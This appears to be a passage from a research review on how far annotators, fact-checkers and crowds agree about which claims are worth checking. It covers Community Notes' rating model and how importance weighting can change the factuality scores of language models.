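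The answer options may partly explain these agreement scores. For interest and harm, annotators chose from five steps between "definitely not" and "definitely", and Fleiss' kappa counts "probably" against "definitely" as a complete disagreement. Skew in the answers may also contribute. Annotators found 79% of the verifiable English tweets interesting but split almost evenly, 160 to 145, on whether a professional should check them. Annotators also reviewed their earlier answers about professional checking when a discussion led to a change in the guidelines. Alam and colleagues don't say whether they computed the coefficients before or after any revisions.

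The question about professionals measures how hard a claim is to look up as well as whether it is worth checking. Annotators could answer that a tweet deserved checking but was "too trivial" for a professional, because anyone could look it up. One example is the claim that China has 24 times more people than Italy. Of the 145 English tweets whose final label was "no", 64 were considered too trivial in this sense. Many of them might have passed ClaimBuster's test. Annotators can judge how hard a claim is to look up without sharing values, which may be why they agreed more.

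The gap is smaller still in the larger dataset that followed, which Alam, Shaar and colleagues (2021) present in *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic*. CheckThat! took its 2022 English tweets from this dataset, so the kappas of 0.75 and 0.70 that Majer and Šnajder list are for its annotations.

*WorthIt* (Daffara, Ramponi and Tonelli, 2025), an Italian study, adapted the same guidelines and had two annotators label 2,160 tweets about migration, climate change and public health. Alpha was 0.83 for verifiability and 0.69 for check-worthiness. After each of four rounds, the annotators discussed their disagreements, corrected slips of attention and kept the disagreements that came from reading a tweet differently. Most of the remaining disagreements are therefore ones that discussion did not resolve, although the annotators themselves decided what counted as a slip.

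Even 0.69 probably overstates how much the annotators agreed about which tweets were worth checking. They rated worth only for tweets they considered verifiable, but the coefficient covers the whole dataset. Tweets that both considered unverifiable were apparently counted as agreement that they weren't worth checking. According to the published counts, both annotators considered 1,341 tweets verifiable and agreed that 739 of these were worth checking. From these counts, Cohen's kappa for worth on the 1,341 tweets must be between 0.48 and 0.69, compared with 0.70 when the same calculation covers all 2,160. The exact value depends on how each annotator rated the tweets that only one of them considered verifiable.

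Most of the disagreements were over tweets that only the first annotator found check-worthy. There were 272 of these, compared with 45 that only the second annotator found check-worthy. Of the tweets they considered verifiable, the first annotator marked 72% as worth checking and the second 55%. They may have ranked the tweets in much the same order but used different thresholds for what was worth checking.

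### What becomes of disputed claims

Each team had to decide what to do when annotators disagreed, and several of them discarded information that a later user might want.

| Dataset | Question or labels for worth | Annotators | Agreement on worth | Disputed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimBuster | Would the public want to know whether it is true? | 101 trained coders | None reported | Dropped |
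| CheckThat! 2018 | Did FactCheck.org check it? | One organisation | None possible | None recorded |
| COVID-19 pilot | Should a professional fact-checker verify it? | 2 to 5 per batch | Fleiss' kappa 0.8 | Discussed until settled |
| TrClaim-19 (Turkish) | Does the tweet contain a check-worthy claim? | 7 volunteers and 2 authors, 3 per tweet | Fleiss' kappa 0.23 | Majority vote |
| MM-Claims | Is it harmful, up to date, urgent or breaking news? | 9 students and 4 researchers, 3 per tweet | Alpha 0.39 and 0.47 | Majority vote, with a rule for three-way splits |
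| Israeli parliament | Worth checking, not worth checking, not factual | 3 linguists | Mean kappa 0.58 | Majority vote on the shared sentences; one annotator for most others |
| WorthIt (Italian) | Five steps from "definitely no" to "definitely yes" | 2 experts | Alpha 0.69 | Slips corrected, both labels published |
| Hate speech forum | ClaimBuster's labels, with a longer definition | 3 experts | Alpha 0.54 | Majority vote, with a fourth expert for three-way splits |

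A majority vote can hide disagreement among annotators. Of the 875 tweets labeled check-worthy in the Turkish data, 598, just over two thirds, got that label by two votes to one. Kartal and Kutlu concluded that graded labels would suit the task better than yes-or-no labels, and graded labels can be derived from their data because they recorded every vote.

The rule for combining labels can also change how many claims count as check-worthy. For their experiments, Daffara and colleagues counted a tweet only if both annotators had marked it, which gave 739 tweets, or 34% of the dataset. If one annotator had been enough, there would have been 1,056, or 49%. The stricter rule might suit a newsroom with only two fact-checkers, while a platform worried about missing a dangerous rumour might prefer the looser one.

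When three annotators in MM-Claims chose three different labels for a tweet, Cheema and colleagues labelled it "claim but not check-worthy" because two of the three had at least seen a claim. That is a sensible compromise, but only one annotator had chosen that label. The researchers also published a version of the dataset without the 320 tweets, about 9% of the total, on which annotators had split three ways over check-worthiness or the image.

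Combined labels can agree with each other much more than the individual annotators do. Ocampo and colleagues tried a cheaper procedure in which one expert and a language model labelled every claim, and a second expert resolved their disagreements. The final labels matched those of the three-expert procedure with a kappa of 0.80, well above the agreement between any two of the three experts. But both procedures used the same first expert's labels, which raises the kappa. The result suggests that the cheaper procedure is a reasonable substitute for the three-expert one, although the judgments themselves remain just as contested.

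### Whether fuller guidelines help a language model

Guidelines that fully described how annotators decide should let a newcomer reproduce their labels. Majer and Šnajder tested this with language models as the newcomers. At the first level, they simply asked whether a sentence contained a check-worthy claim. At the next they defined the task and named the labels, then they explained the labels, and finally they added examples from the guidelines. They scored the answers with F1, which here is high only if the model finds most of the check-worthy claims and marks few others. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo:

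| Dataset | Bare question | Labels named | Labels explained | Examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimBuster | 0.805 | 0.885 | 0.889 | 0.927 |
| CheckThat! 2022 tweets | 0.467 | 0.552 | 0.583 | 0.556 |
| Environmental claims | 0.416 | 0.773 | 0.690 | 0.596 |
| COVID-19 news | 0.583 | 0.572 | 0.480 | 0.523 |

More guidance steadily improved results only on ClaimBuster. Scores there were inflated because the test used only sentences that experts had agreed on, which left out the hardest cases. The dataset had also been public for years, and Majer and Šnajder suspect that the GPT models had seen it in training, which would also have raised their scores. The smaller Llama 3 8B, also tested, did worse on ClaimBuster with the full guidelines than with the question alone.

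On the CheckThat! tweets, the best score is not far above the 0.415 expected from random guessing. Majer and Šnajder blame the yes-or-no label, which combines different reasons. A tweet can be a "no" because it is a joke, because nobody cares, or because anyone could look it up. The guidelines for COVID-19 news only list four topics, with no mention of check-worthiness, which may be why GPT-4 Turbo did best without the guidelines.

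The models were also weak by present standards, and a newer one might make better use of long instructions. But weakness can't fully explain the results, because the same model did better with the full guidelines on one dataset and worse on another. BERT, a much older and smaller model, was trained on labelled sentences without the guidelines. It scored 0.938 on ClaimBuster and 0.822 on environmental claims, slightly better than any of the prompted models. Annotators evidently followed some regular habits that the guidelines didn't describe, or didn't describe in a form the prompted models could use.

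Two other studies support this conclusion. Goldin and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 56 parliamentary sentences, and it matched the linguists' majority label 38% of the time with labels alone, 48% with definitions, and 59% with definitions and four real examples of each label. The definition of "worth checking" they gave the model describes verifiability, since it refers to a claim that can be verified or debunked and gives "The Earth is flat" as the example. Daffara and colleagues tried four small models with and without their guidelines, and all four scored best without them.

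Even with the full guidelines, all three of Majer and Šnajder's models marked one ClaimBuster sentence as check-worthy when the experts had not. In it, a candidate called for an end to the "fiasco in Central America", a policy that he said had "actually increased Cuban and Soviet influence". A voter in the 1980s could easily have agreed with the models, and a rule about what interests the public doesn't determine whether the models or the experts were right.

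## Do professional fact-checkers and crowds pick the same claims?

Professional fact-checkers seldom choose the same claims as each other, but when they do, they nearly always agree on whether the claim is true. Crowds that fact-check on social media seem to choose different claims from the professionals, although direct comparisons are scarce. A newsroom's choices reflect its staff, readers and rules as well as its view of what matters.

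### Nine outlets and four debates

Nine outlets, including PolitiFact, NPR and the Guardian, fact-checked the three presidential debates and the vice-presidential debate in the 2016 US election. *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* counts how many of the nine chose to check each of the debates' 5,415 sentences.

| Chosen by at least | Sentences | Rough number expected by chance |
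|---|---|---|
| 1 outlet | 880 | 1,130 |
| 2 outlets | 388 | 420 |
| 3 outlets | 197 | 100 |
| 4 outlets | 97 | 15 |
| 5 outlets | 57 | 2 |
| All 9 outlets | 1 | 0 |

The researchers considered this agreement low. They explained that each outlet followed its own editorial line and did not try to be exhaustive. Of the 880 sentences, 492 interested only one outlet.

The last column shows what would have happened if each outlet had picked the same number of sentences at random from those that state a fact. It assumes that a third of all sentences do, which is about the share in the ClaimBuster debates according to counts from Allein and Moens. Five or more outlets picked each of 57 sentences, compared with about two expected by chance. The outlets evidently agreed on a small core of claims and added many choices of their own.

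The nine outlets also checked very different numbers of sentences. NPR chose 371 and the Washington Post chose 95. Even if all nine had ranked the sentences identically, they could have had at most 80 in common, because the overlap in each debate can't exceed the smallest number any outlet chose.

Counting sentences instead of claims lowers the overlap further because, as Konstantinovskiy and colleagues note, these outlets didn't mark every repetition of a claim. If one outlet marked the first instance and another the second, they count as disagreeing even though they picked the same claim.

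### How often two fact-checkers check the same statement

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker column on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race. Wikipedia's article *Fact checking* reports 1,178 checks by PolitiFact, 325 by the Post, and 77 statements that both checked. Lim describes the overlap as one statement in ten, which fits the share of all 1,503 checks that covered a statement the other outlet also checked. The 77 statements made up 24% of the Post's checks but 7% of PolitiFact's, so an overlap figure is hard to interpret unless its denominator is given.

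Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found a similarly small overlap in a larger comparison, *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*. They used software to match 11,639 checks by Snopes, which began by investigating internet rumours, with 10,710 by PolitiFact. Only 749 of the Snopes claims, or 6.4%, had a match. In a test on Lim's data, a quarter of the software's matches were wrong, and it missed 31% of the real ones (Lee and colleagues' appendix on matching claims, 2023). If these errors were equally common in the main comparison, they would nearly cancel out, and the true overlap would be about 7%.

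The Washington Post's coverage of Donald Trump's first presidency shows that overlap between fact-checkers depends heavily on how many claims they cover. The Post tried to record all of his false or misleading statements, and its database grew to 30,573. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, searched it for 513 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated "half true" or worse, and found 77.4% of them. By comparison, in Lim's data, the Post had covered only 7% of the claims PolitiFact checked.

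The comparison isn't exact, since Lim's data included other candidates and statements that PolitiFact rated true. Markowitz and colleagues also accepted matches up to three days apart if the topic and some of the wording were the same. With about 20 statements a day in the database, a few matches may be accidental, but that could hardly explain a rise from 7% to 77%. Most likely, the Post was checking far more statements. Fact-checkers who kept to their usual selection overlapped much less. In a random sample of 100 Trump statements checked by PolitiFact, FactCheck.org had covered 21 and Snopes 8.

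| Fact-checkers compared | Statements in common | Verdicts on those statements |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact and the Post, 2013–2016 | 77 of PolitiFact's 1,178 | 49 the same, 22 close |
| Snopes and PolitiFact, 2016–2022 | 749 of Snopes' 11,639 | 521 the same, 1 real contradiction |
| PolitiFact and the Post's Trump database | 77.4% of 513 | Moderate correlation in severity (0.45) |
| PolitiFact and FactCheck.org on Trump | 21 of 100 | No conflicts over true or false |
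| PolitiFact and Snopes on Trump | 8 of 100 | No conflicts over true or false |

### How often their verdicts agree

Although these overlaps are small, fact-checkers often agree on whether the claims they share are true. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers claims in advertisements from 2008 and 2012. In every comparison, FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Post reached similar conclusions on at least 95% of the claims they shared. Lim found good agreement on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements rated "half true" or "mostly false".

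Snopes and PolitiFact gave different ratings to 228 of the 749 matched claims. Lee and colleagues read these cases and attributed 98 to differences between the rating scales and 13 to timing, as when Snopes called a rumour unproven and PolitiFact called it false three days later. In another 57, the software had matched two different claims, such as "five people died" in the Capitol riot and "only one person died".

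Another 59 differences arose because the two organisations focused on different parts of a claim. For example, both found that members of Congress had not voted themselves a 21% pay rise in 2022. Snopes rated the claim "false", but PolitiFact chose "mostly false" because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. They agreed on the facts but differed over how much the budgets mattered, so different verdicts can reflect disagreement about importance.

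The only real contradiction was about Ben Carson, who wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose citizenship. Snopes took this to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact thought it could include any American.

These studies may somewhat overstate agreement. Lee and colleagues reread only the pairs with different ratings. Some of the 521 pairs with the same rating were probably mismatched too, and got the same rating because most fact-checks end in "false". The Post's Trump database contained only statements it considered false or misleading, so if the Post had checked one of PolitiFact's 513 statements and found it true, Markowitz and colleagues would have counted its absence as a difference in selection. They did check the reverse case, and found that only one of 64 statements PolitiFact rated "true" or "mostly true" was in the Post's database.

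### Why low overlap is weak evidence about importance

Two editors could agree completely on which claims matter and still publish different checks. A small team that can check only three claims from a debate might choose the most important one and two that suit its expertise. It might also skip a claim that a rival has already covered, since readers can find that check elsewhere. Fact-checkers don't always avoid repetition, and PolitiFact cited Snopes' earlier check when it took up the rumour that had been unproven. But when they do, the overlap between their published checks falls because both considered the claim important.

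Their published rules also differ. According to Allein and Moens, PolitiFact looks for significant, potentially misleading statements that others are likely to repeat and an ordinary person might question. It also concentrates on the party in power while trying to balance its coverage of Democrats and Republicans. Snopes checks what its readers search for and ask about, and says it avoids judging a claim's importance. Its choice of claims therefore doesn't show which ones its staff consider most important. Full Fact chooses topics of national interest where it has expertise and reference sources exist.

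FactCheck.org does not publish every claim it checks. Its staff ask the speaker for evidence when they suspect that a statement is wrong, and publish nothing if the evidence is good. Allein and Moens note that datasets built from its articles, such as the early CheckThat! ones, therefore label these statements "not check-worthy", although FactCheck.org considered them worth a first check. Snopes publishes more confirmations. Lee and colleagues found that 29% of Snopes's checks ended in "true" or "mostly true", compared with 11% of PolitiFact's. Part of the gap between the two therefore comes from different decisions about whether to tell readers that a doubtful-sounding claim is correct.

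Ranking claims by the harm they could do is one way to make selection more explicit. Sehat and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation as a Harm*, interviewed 23 fact-checkers and found that they already considered harm, but usually without a fixed procedure. Their FABLE framework has five criteria: how far a claim could divide society, whether it encourages people to act, how believable it is, how likely it is to spread, and whether it exploits its audience. The claim that the tetanus vaccine causes infertility would score high on action, because someone who believed it might refuse the vaccine.

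Such questions help editors explain their choices, but two editors can still weigh division against physical danger differently. They may also disagree about the harm itself, as annotators often did in the COVID-19 pilot.

### Meta's decision to end fact-checking in the US

How fact-checkers choose claims became a public dispute in January 2025. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it was ending the US part of a programme that had paid outside organisations to check posts since 2016. In the announcement, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the company's content moderation had "gone too far", according to the think tank ITIF's *Meta Community Notes and Content Moderation in a Free Market* (2025).

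Kaplan argued that experts have biases like everyone else, and that these had influenced what some fact-checkers chose to check and how. A news report, *Meta Ends Third-party Fact-Checking, Adds ‘Community Notes’ System* (2025), summarises related complaints that fact-checkers had checked too much legitimate political debate and that a programme meant to inform people had often become "a tool to censor".

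Fact-checkers replied that they had never removed anyone's posts. Angie Drobnic Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, said that fact-checkers had added information, and PolitiFact's Aaron Sharockman said that Meta alone decided what penalties followed a rating. In an open letter, fact-checkers pointed out that Meta's rules had exempted politicians from the programme. These replies answer the charge of censorship better than the charge of bias, although the exemption shows that Meta itself partly determined which claims were checked.

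The studies of overlap can't show whether the selection was biased. High agreement on verdicts doesn't rule out bias, because outlets could share a bias about what to check and still judge each claim correctly. Markowitz and colleagues repeated their comparison for Joe Biden's first 100 days to look for signs of ideology, and found 6 of PolitiFact's 11 statements in the Post's list. Eleven statements are too few to show much, and even if two outlets make the same choices, they may not treat the parties alike. Testing for bias properly would require comparable claims from both parties, including those that nobody checked.

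It would also need a standard of fairness, and fact-checkers don't share one. PolitiFact tries to balance its coverage of the parties. Markowitz and colleagues argue that if some politicians mislead more often than others, fact-checking should reveal the imbalance. An outlet that follows either rule will look biased to someone who prefers the other.

Meta's fact-checking programme was still running outside the US in September 2026, when the company began testing Community Notes, the system that replaced the programme in the US, in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the public could not see the notes during the test and that fact-checking continued. Meta suggested that its work with fact-checkers could end, according to *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (Bell,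 2026). The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, urged the company to keep both systems, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). LatamChequea, a network of 47 fact-checking organisations, also asked Meta not to replace professional fact-checking.

Ending Meta's programme elsewhere would probably reduce the number of claims that professionals can check. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counts 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026, down from 441 at the end of 2025. Nearly 160 projects were part of Meta's programme in early 2025. Two of the comparisons above depend on the Post's Fact Checker column, which closed after its longtime writer, Glenn Kessler, left in July 2025.

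### How Community Notes decides which notes to show

X, formerly Twitter, developed Community Notes, and Meta based its version on X's algorithm. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them. On Meta's platforms, people apply to take part, and the company admits eligible applicants from a waiting list "gradually and randomly", according to the Oversight Board. Kaplan told Fox News that a note would not limit a post's distribution or bring any penalty.

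The process starts when a contributor picks a post and writes a note. This corresponds to a newsroom's choice of claim, and if nobody writes a note, the post goes no further. Other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The core model in X's public documentation then predicts each rating:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here r̂ᵤₙ is the predicted rating of note n by rater u, and the other terms are:

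- μ, the general level of ratings across all raters and notes
- iᵤ, how generous the rater is
- iₙ, how helpful the note is after allowing for everything else
- fᵤ, the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints
- fₙ, the note's position on the same scale

The product fᵤ × fₙ is positive when the rater and note are on the same side of the scale, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. The software estimates viewpoints from the ratings alone, so people who like the same notes end up close together. In the US, the scale has roughly followed the left-right political divide.

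The software estimates all the terms together by fitting its predictions to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values that is heavier on iₙ than on the viewpoint terms. As a result, iₙ stays low if shared viewpoint can explain why people liked a note. A note needs at least five ratings, and in the core model it appears publicly if iₙ reaches about 0.40. X has added further models and safeguards, but the basic method is the same.

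Suppose that μ is 0.15, that all raters are equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and that nine in ten of them are at +0.8 on the viewpoint scale and the rest at −0.8. Two invented notes would fare as follows:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, iₙ | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Viewpoint, fₙ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Predicted rating from the majority | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Predicted rating from the minority | 0.52 | 0.05 |
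| Average predicted rating | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Appears publicly | Yes | No |

A simple vote would favour Note B, which has the higher average, but the note stays hidden because its support comes almost entirely from one side. Requiring support from both sides protects readers from a majority that wants to label its opponents' posts, but it also gives a minority considerable power to keep an accurate note hidden.

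Around 10% of Community Notes written on X are shown publicly, according to *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026). Meta reported more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes after a year and a half of its own program in the US. Mündges treats these as published notes and calculates about 0.036 per contributor, though many contributors may never have written one.

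A note on X can stay hidden even when contributors agree about the facts, because they can rate it unhelpful if they think the post doesn't need a note. Someone may agree with a note but reject it because the post is a joke or the error is trivial. The rating thus combines accuracy with importance, much as ClaimBuster's labels combine factuality with public interest. If one side considers an error serious and the other trivial, the note is likely to stay hidden.

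*Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between a crowd and professionals. Community Notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. This shows that notes were a poor substitute for that website's work, but not that contributors considered the other 97% unimportant. A post would appear without a note if nobody wrote one, too few people rated it, or raters with different viewpoints disagreed about it.

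## Do people agree on which claims matter in an AI system's answer?

In one small test, people agreed closely on which claims directly answered a question. People agree much less on the looser question of whether a claim is relevant or worth checking.

Annotators labelling an AI system's answer can judge each claim against the user's question, whereas ClaimBuster's coders had to imagine what the public wanted to know. The same claim can therefore get different labels for different questions. For example, the claim that Tokyo became the capital in 1869 is background if the user asked what the capital of Japan is, but it is the whole answer if the user asked when Tokyo became the capital.

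Annotators may still have to guess why the user asked. Someone who asks what causes ringworm may be curious, or may have a rash and want to treat it. *ExpertQA* (2023) reduced this guesswork by having experts judge answers to questions they had written themselves. The experts also judged separately whether each claim was relevant to answering the question and whether it needed a citation.

### What consensus labels hide

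Early work on AI answers kept the term "check-worthy" but changed its meaning. In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) split 94 ChatGPT answers, most of them chosen as likely to contain errors, into 678 claims. They assumed that people who ask a language model a question want to know whether every factual claim in the answer is true. Annotators labelled 661 of the 678 claims check-worthy. Of the other 17, 16 were opinions and one was a statement that wasn't a claim. In practice, "check-worthy" meant little more than "factual", and a program that labelled every claim check-worthy would have been right 97.5% of the time.

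The annotators also rated each claim's importance to the answer, putting 419 claims in the top level, 227 in the middle and 32 at the bottom. Wang and colleagues took this to mean that users care about almost the whole answer. But the ratings came from ten researchers, from master's students to professors, and the published guidelines explain check-worthiness but don't define the three levels of importance. The annotators also considered a larger share of whole sentences unimportant (15%) than of claims (5%).

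Wang and colleagues give no agreement coefficient for importance. Their annotators worked in pairs, labelled independently, and then discussed each disagreement until they agreed. Cases that a third person couldn't help settle were discarded. The published labels don't show how often the two annotators initially disagreed or who changed their mind. Two people assigning importance at random, in the same proportions as the final labels, would have matched on about half of the claims, and discussion could still have produced the same totals. Each pair also had its own set of answers, so if one pair was more willing than another to label claims important, its answers would seem to contain more important claims.

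### A simple test for direct answers

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used a more concrete definition of importance. Its Japanese dataset, JSFactCheckBench, has 1,913 claims from 170 answers by eleven language models. The 85 questions, such as "Is it free to call an ambulance in Japan?", came from misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media.

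| Label | Test | Example for the ambulance question | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | On its own, the claim answers at least part of the question | "Calling an ambulance is generally free of charge." | 483 (25.2%) |
| Sub | The claim is related to the question but doesn't answer it | "Medical treatment at the receiving hospital may incur a fee." | 1,250 (65.3%) |
| Irrelevant | The claim is unrelated to what the user asked | "Fire engines in Japan are red." | 180 (9.4%) |

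A main claim can be false. One model wrongly answered that calling an ambulance normally costs money, and that claim is labelled main. Under the guidelines, even "I do not know" counts as main, because it responds directly to the question.

Three professional annotators read each question and answer and labelled every claim independently. A majority vote settled 97% of the importance labels, and two more annotators discussed the rest. This sounds like strong agreement, but with three people and three labels, a vote fails only when everyone chooses a different label. If the annotators had labelled at random in the final proportions, the probability of this would have been:

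6 × 0.252 × 0.653 × 0.094 ≈ 0.09

The 6 is the number of ways to distribute three different labels among three people. A majority vote would therefore have settled about 91% of the labels even if the annotators hadn't read the claims. The 97% also doesn't measure disputes between "main" and "sub", which are probably the most common kind. If the annotators had never used "irrelevant", they could have split two to one on every claim and a vote would still have settled all of them.

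In a second, more informative check, two new annotators independently relabelled 50 claims, and both matched the original importance label on 96% of them. Random labels in the same proportions would all match about 30% of the time (0.252³ + 0.653³ + 0.094³), so chance can't explain the result. But with only 50 claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 99%. The original label was also a combined one, which is usually more stable than one person's. A kappa computed from the three original annotators' 5,856 labels would have been better evidence, but Niwa and colleagues don't report one.

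The questions probably also made it easier for annotators to agree. Many are about whether a single statement is true, such as "Did Azerbaijan originate from Turkey?", so the claim that answers them is easy to recognise. No single claim answers a request for advice on changing careers, so annotators might agree less about which parts of the answer are the main ones.

### Accuracy on main claims

Niwa and colleagues gave six language models 1,738 of the claims, each with text from the web page that annotators had used as evidence, if there was one, and asked them to decide whether each claim was supported, refuted or impossible to settle. All six were less accurate on main claims than on sub claims, by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points, a gap that overall accuracy had hidden.

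| Model | All claims | Main | Sub | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 64.8% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 12.4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 10.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 69.9% | 64.8% | 72.5% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 74.1% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.1% | 70.7% | 74.7% | 4.0 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 74.1% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 3.6 |

The gap was statistically significant only for the first three models in the table. Main and sub claims were supported, refuted or unsettled in nearly the same proportions, so a different mix of verdicts doesn't explain the gap. It may exist because main claims concern the rumour itself, which reliable sources may address only indirectly, while many sub claims are ordinary background facts.

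Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, but of the four models with nearly equal overall scores, it was the least accurate on main claims. Sub claims outnumber main claims by about 2.5 to 1, so they largely determine the overall score unless an evaluator gives main claims more weight.

### Looser definitions of relevance

Agreement was lower when annotators had to decide whether a claim was relevant. In a study by Amatya and colleagues, two of the researchers judged the relevance of 266 claims from biographies and other long answers. They agreed on 84.2% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.54. The sample deliberately contained similar numbers of claims that software had labelled relevant and irrelevant, so the figures don't describe agreement on ordinary answers.

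The annotation rules made some cases easy. For example, a model asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez wrote that garden designers consider the soil type, which is true but irrelevant. The rules counted any fact about the person's life, family or work as relevant, but not claims mainly about a related person or organisation. A sentence about a company the person founded could seem to fit either rule. Annotators who were unsure had to choose "irrelevant", which probably made the labels more consistent but recorded doubt as a definite judgment.

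Physicians in one study disagreed more when they rated single sentences than when they rated whole answers. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collected 100 questions from real patients, each with one answer from a physician and two from language models. Three physicians rated each answer, both as a whole and sentence by sentence. The study measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which assumes that random labelling would use every label equally often.

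| What physicians judged | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement from sentence ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Is it medically correct? | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Does it address the patient's question? | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Does it communicate risks? | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

The last column gives two figures, one from comparing the sentence ratings directly and one from first combining them into a verdict on the answer. On a three-point scale, a Randolph's kappa of 0.32 means that two physicians gave a sentence the same rating only about 55% of the time. Skewed labels don't lower Randolph's kappa as they do Cohen's, so they can't explain this low figure. They probably contributed to the high figures for correctness, though, since the physicians considered nearly every sentence correct.

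The definition of relevance suits a whole answer better than a sentence. It includes giving the requested details, leaving out unrelated information and addressing all of the patient's concerns, which a single sentence can seldom do. When a patient asked what causes ringworm, for example, all three answers also described treatment. Physicians could reasonably disagree about whether a sentence on antifungal drugs was unrelated to the question or exactly what the patient needed.

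The physicians weren't always consistent with themselves either. When they rated six answers a second time, they gave the same relevance rating 86% of the time for whole answers and 64% of the time for sentences. Six answers are too few to establish how consistent they were, but some of the disagreement between physicians may come from individuals changing their minds.

People also choose differently from the software that often does this work. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) asked experts to pick the claims most central to an answer, and despite careful instructions, their choices didn't match a language model's. In *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), assessors from NIST, the US standards agency, labelled fewer facts "vital" to a topic than an automatic method did. These comparisons don't show whether the experts or assessors agreed among themselves.

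### Conversations without a question

In many conversations with AI systems, the user isn't asking a factual question. *WILDCLAIMS* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) sampled 3,000 real English conversations with ChatGPT, leaving out mathematics and coding. Only about a third of the requests were for information. Others were for stories, edits or role play, but the replies still contained factual claims. One user wanted a fake lawsuit about being punched in a park in Ontario, and ChatGPT based it on a "Torture Act" that doesn't exist. The invented law is harmless in a joke but not in a document the user plans to file.

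In Joko and colleagues' study, two of the researchers judged whether each of 200 claims was worth checking and needed outside sources to verify it. They didn't tie importance to the user's request. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.67 for 100 claims extracted with a simple prompt and 0.58 for 100 extracted with VeriScore's method. Given the share of claims each annotator marked, these figures imply about 16 disagreements in the first set and 20 in the second, a difference too small to show that one kind of claim is harder to judge. The two annotators marked similar numbers of claims in each set, so neither was much stricter overall, unlike the annotators in the Italian study of tweets.

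GPT-4.1 gave very different results depending on the prompt. Joko and colleagues had it label all the claims twice, once with a prompt based on early ClaimBuster work and once with one based on Majer and Šnajder's. It marked 91% of VeriScore's claims as check-worthy with the first prompt and 52% with the second. The model and claims were the same, so the difference must come mainly from the prompts. In the sample of 100 that people labelled, the final share was 64%.

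### Fewer value judgments or an easier task?

These studies don't show that giving annotators a question is enough to raise agreement. Joko and colleagues' annotators, who judged claims without a question, had slightly higher kappas than the pair in Amatya and colleagues' study. The physicians had a question and still disagreed about the relevance of individual sentences. The studies' claims, labels and agreement coefficients differ too much for a precise comparison.

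The 96% agreement in JSFactCheckBench is probably due more to the simple test than to shared views about which claims matter. Annotators decide whether a claim directly answers the question, such as whether "It is Tokyo" answers "What is the capital of Japan?" This is close to reading comprehension, and people with very different priorities can do it equally well. The researchers had already made the value judgment for the annotators by treating direct answers as more important than everything else. To separate the two effects, the same people would need to label the same claims twice, first by this test and then by how much each claim matters to the user, which none of these studies did.

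The test does not measure how much harm a false claim could do. The claim about hospital fees counts only as a sub claim, even though someone afraid of a large bill may need that information before calling an ambulance. The false remark about the tetanus vaccine in an answer about a clinic's opening hours would get the lowest label, "irrelevant".

Of the 250 claims labeled refuted in JSFactCheckBench, 180 (72%) are outside the direct answers, with 172 labeled sub and 8 irrelevant. Niwa and colleagues don't report how many of these errors could hurt someone, but 24 of their 85 questions are about medicine and health. A separate label for potential harm would draw attention to dangerous remarks, though annotators might disagree about it, as they often did in the COVID-19 pilot.

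## Does disagreement about importance change an AI system's factuality score?

Disagreement about importance can change which of two AI systems gets the higher factuality score, but only if the systems make mistakes on different kinds of claims. If one system is more accurate on both central and minor claims, evaluators with different priorities will still rank it first.

The usual factuality score is the share of an answer's atomic claims that the evidence supports. It counts every claim equally, so a long answer can score well despite a serious mistake. For example, an answer about the solar system with 20 claims scores 95% whether its only false claim is that there are nine planets or is about the planets' order.

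### How a weight can reverse a ranking

Suppose that two models answer the same question and their answers cover the same ten points. Model P gets nine right but misses the main one. Model Q gets eight right, including the main one. If the main claim has weight w and each of the others has weight 1, the scores are:

P = 9 / (w + 9)

Q = (w + 7) / (w + 9)

Q overtakes P once w exceeds 2.

| Weight of the main claim | Model P | Model Q |
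|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1.5 | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| 2 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| 4 | 69.2% | 84.6% |

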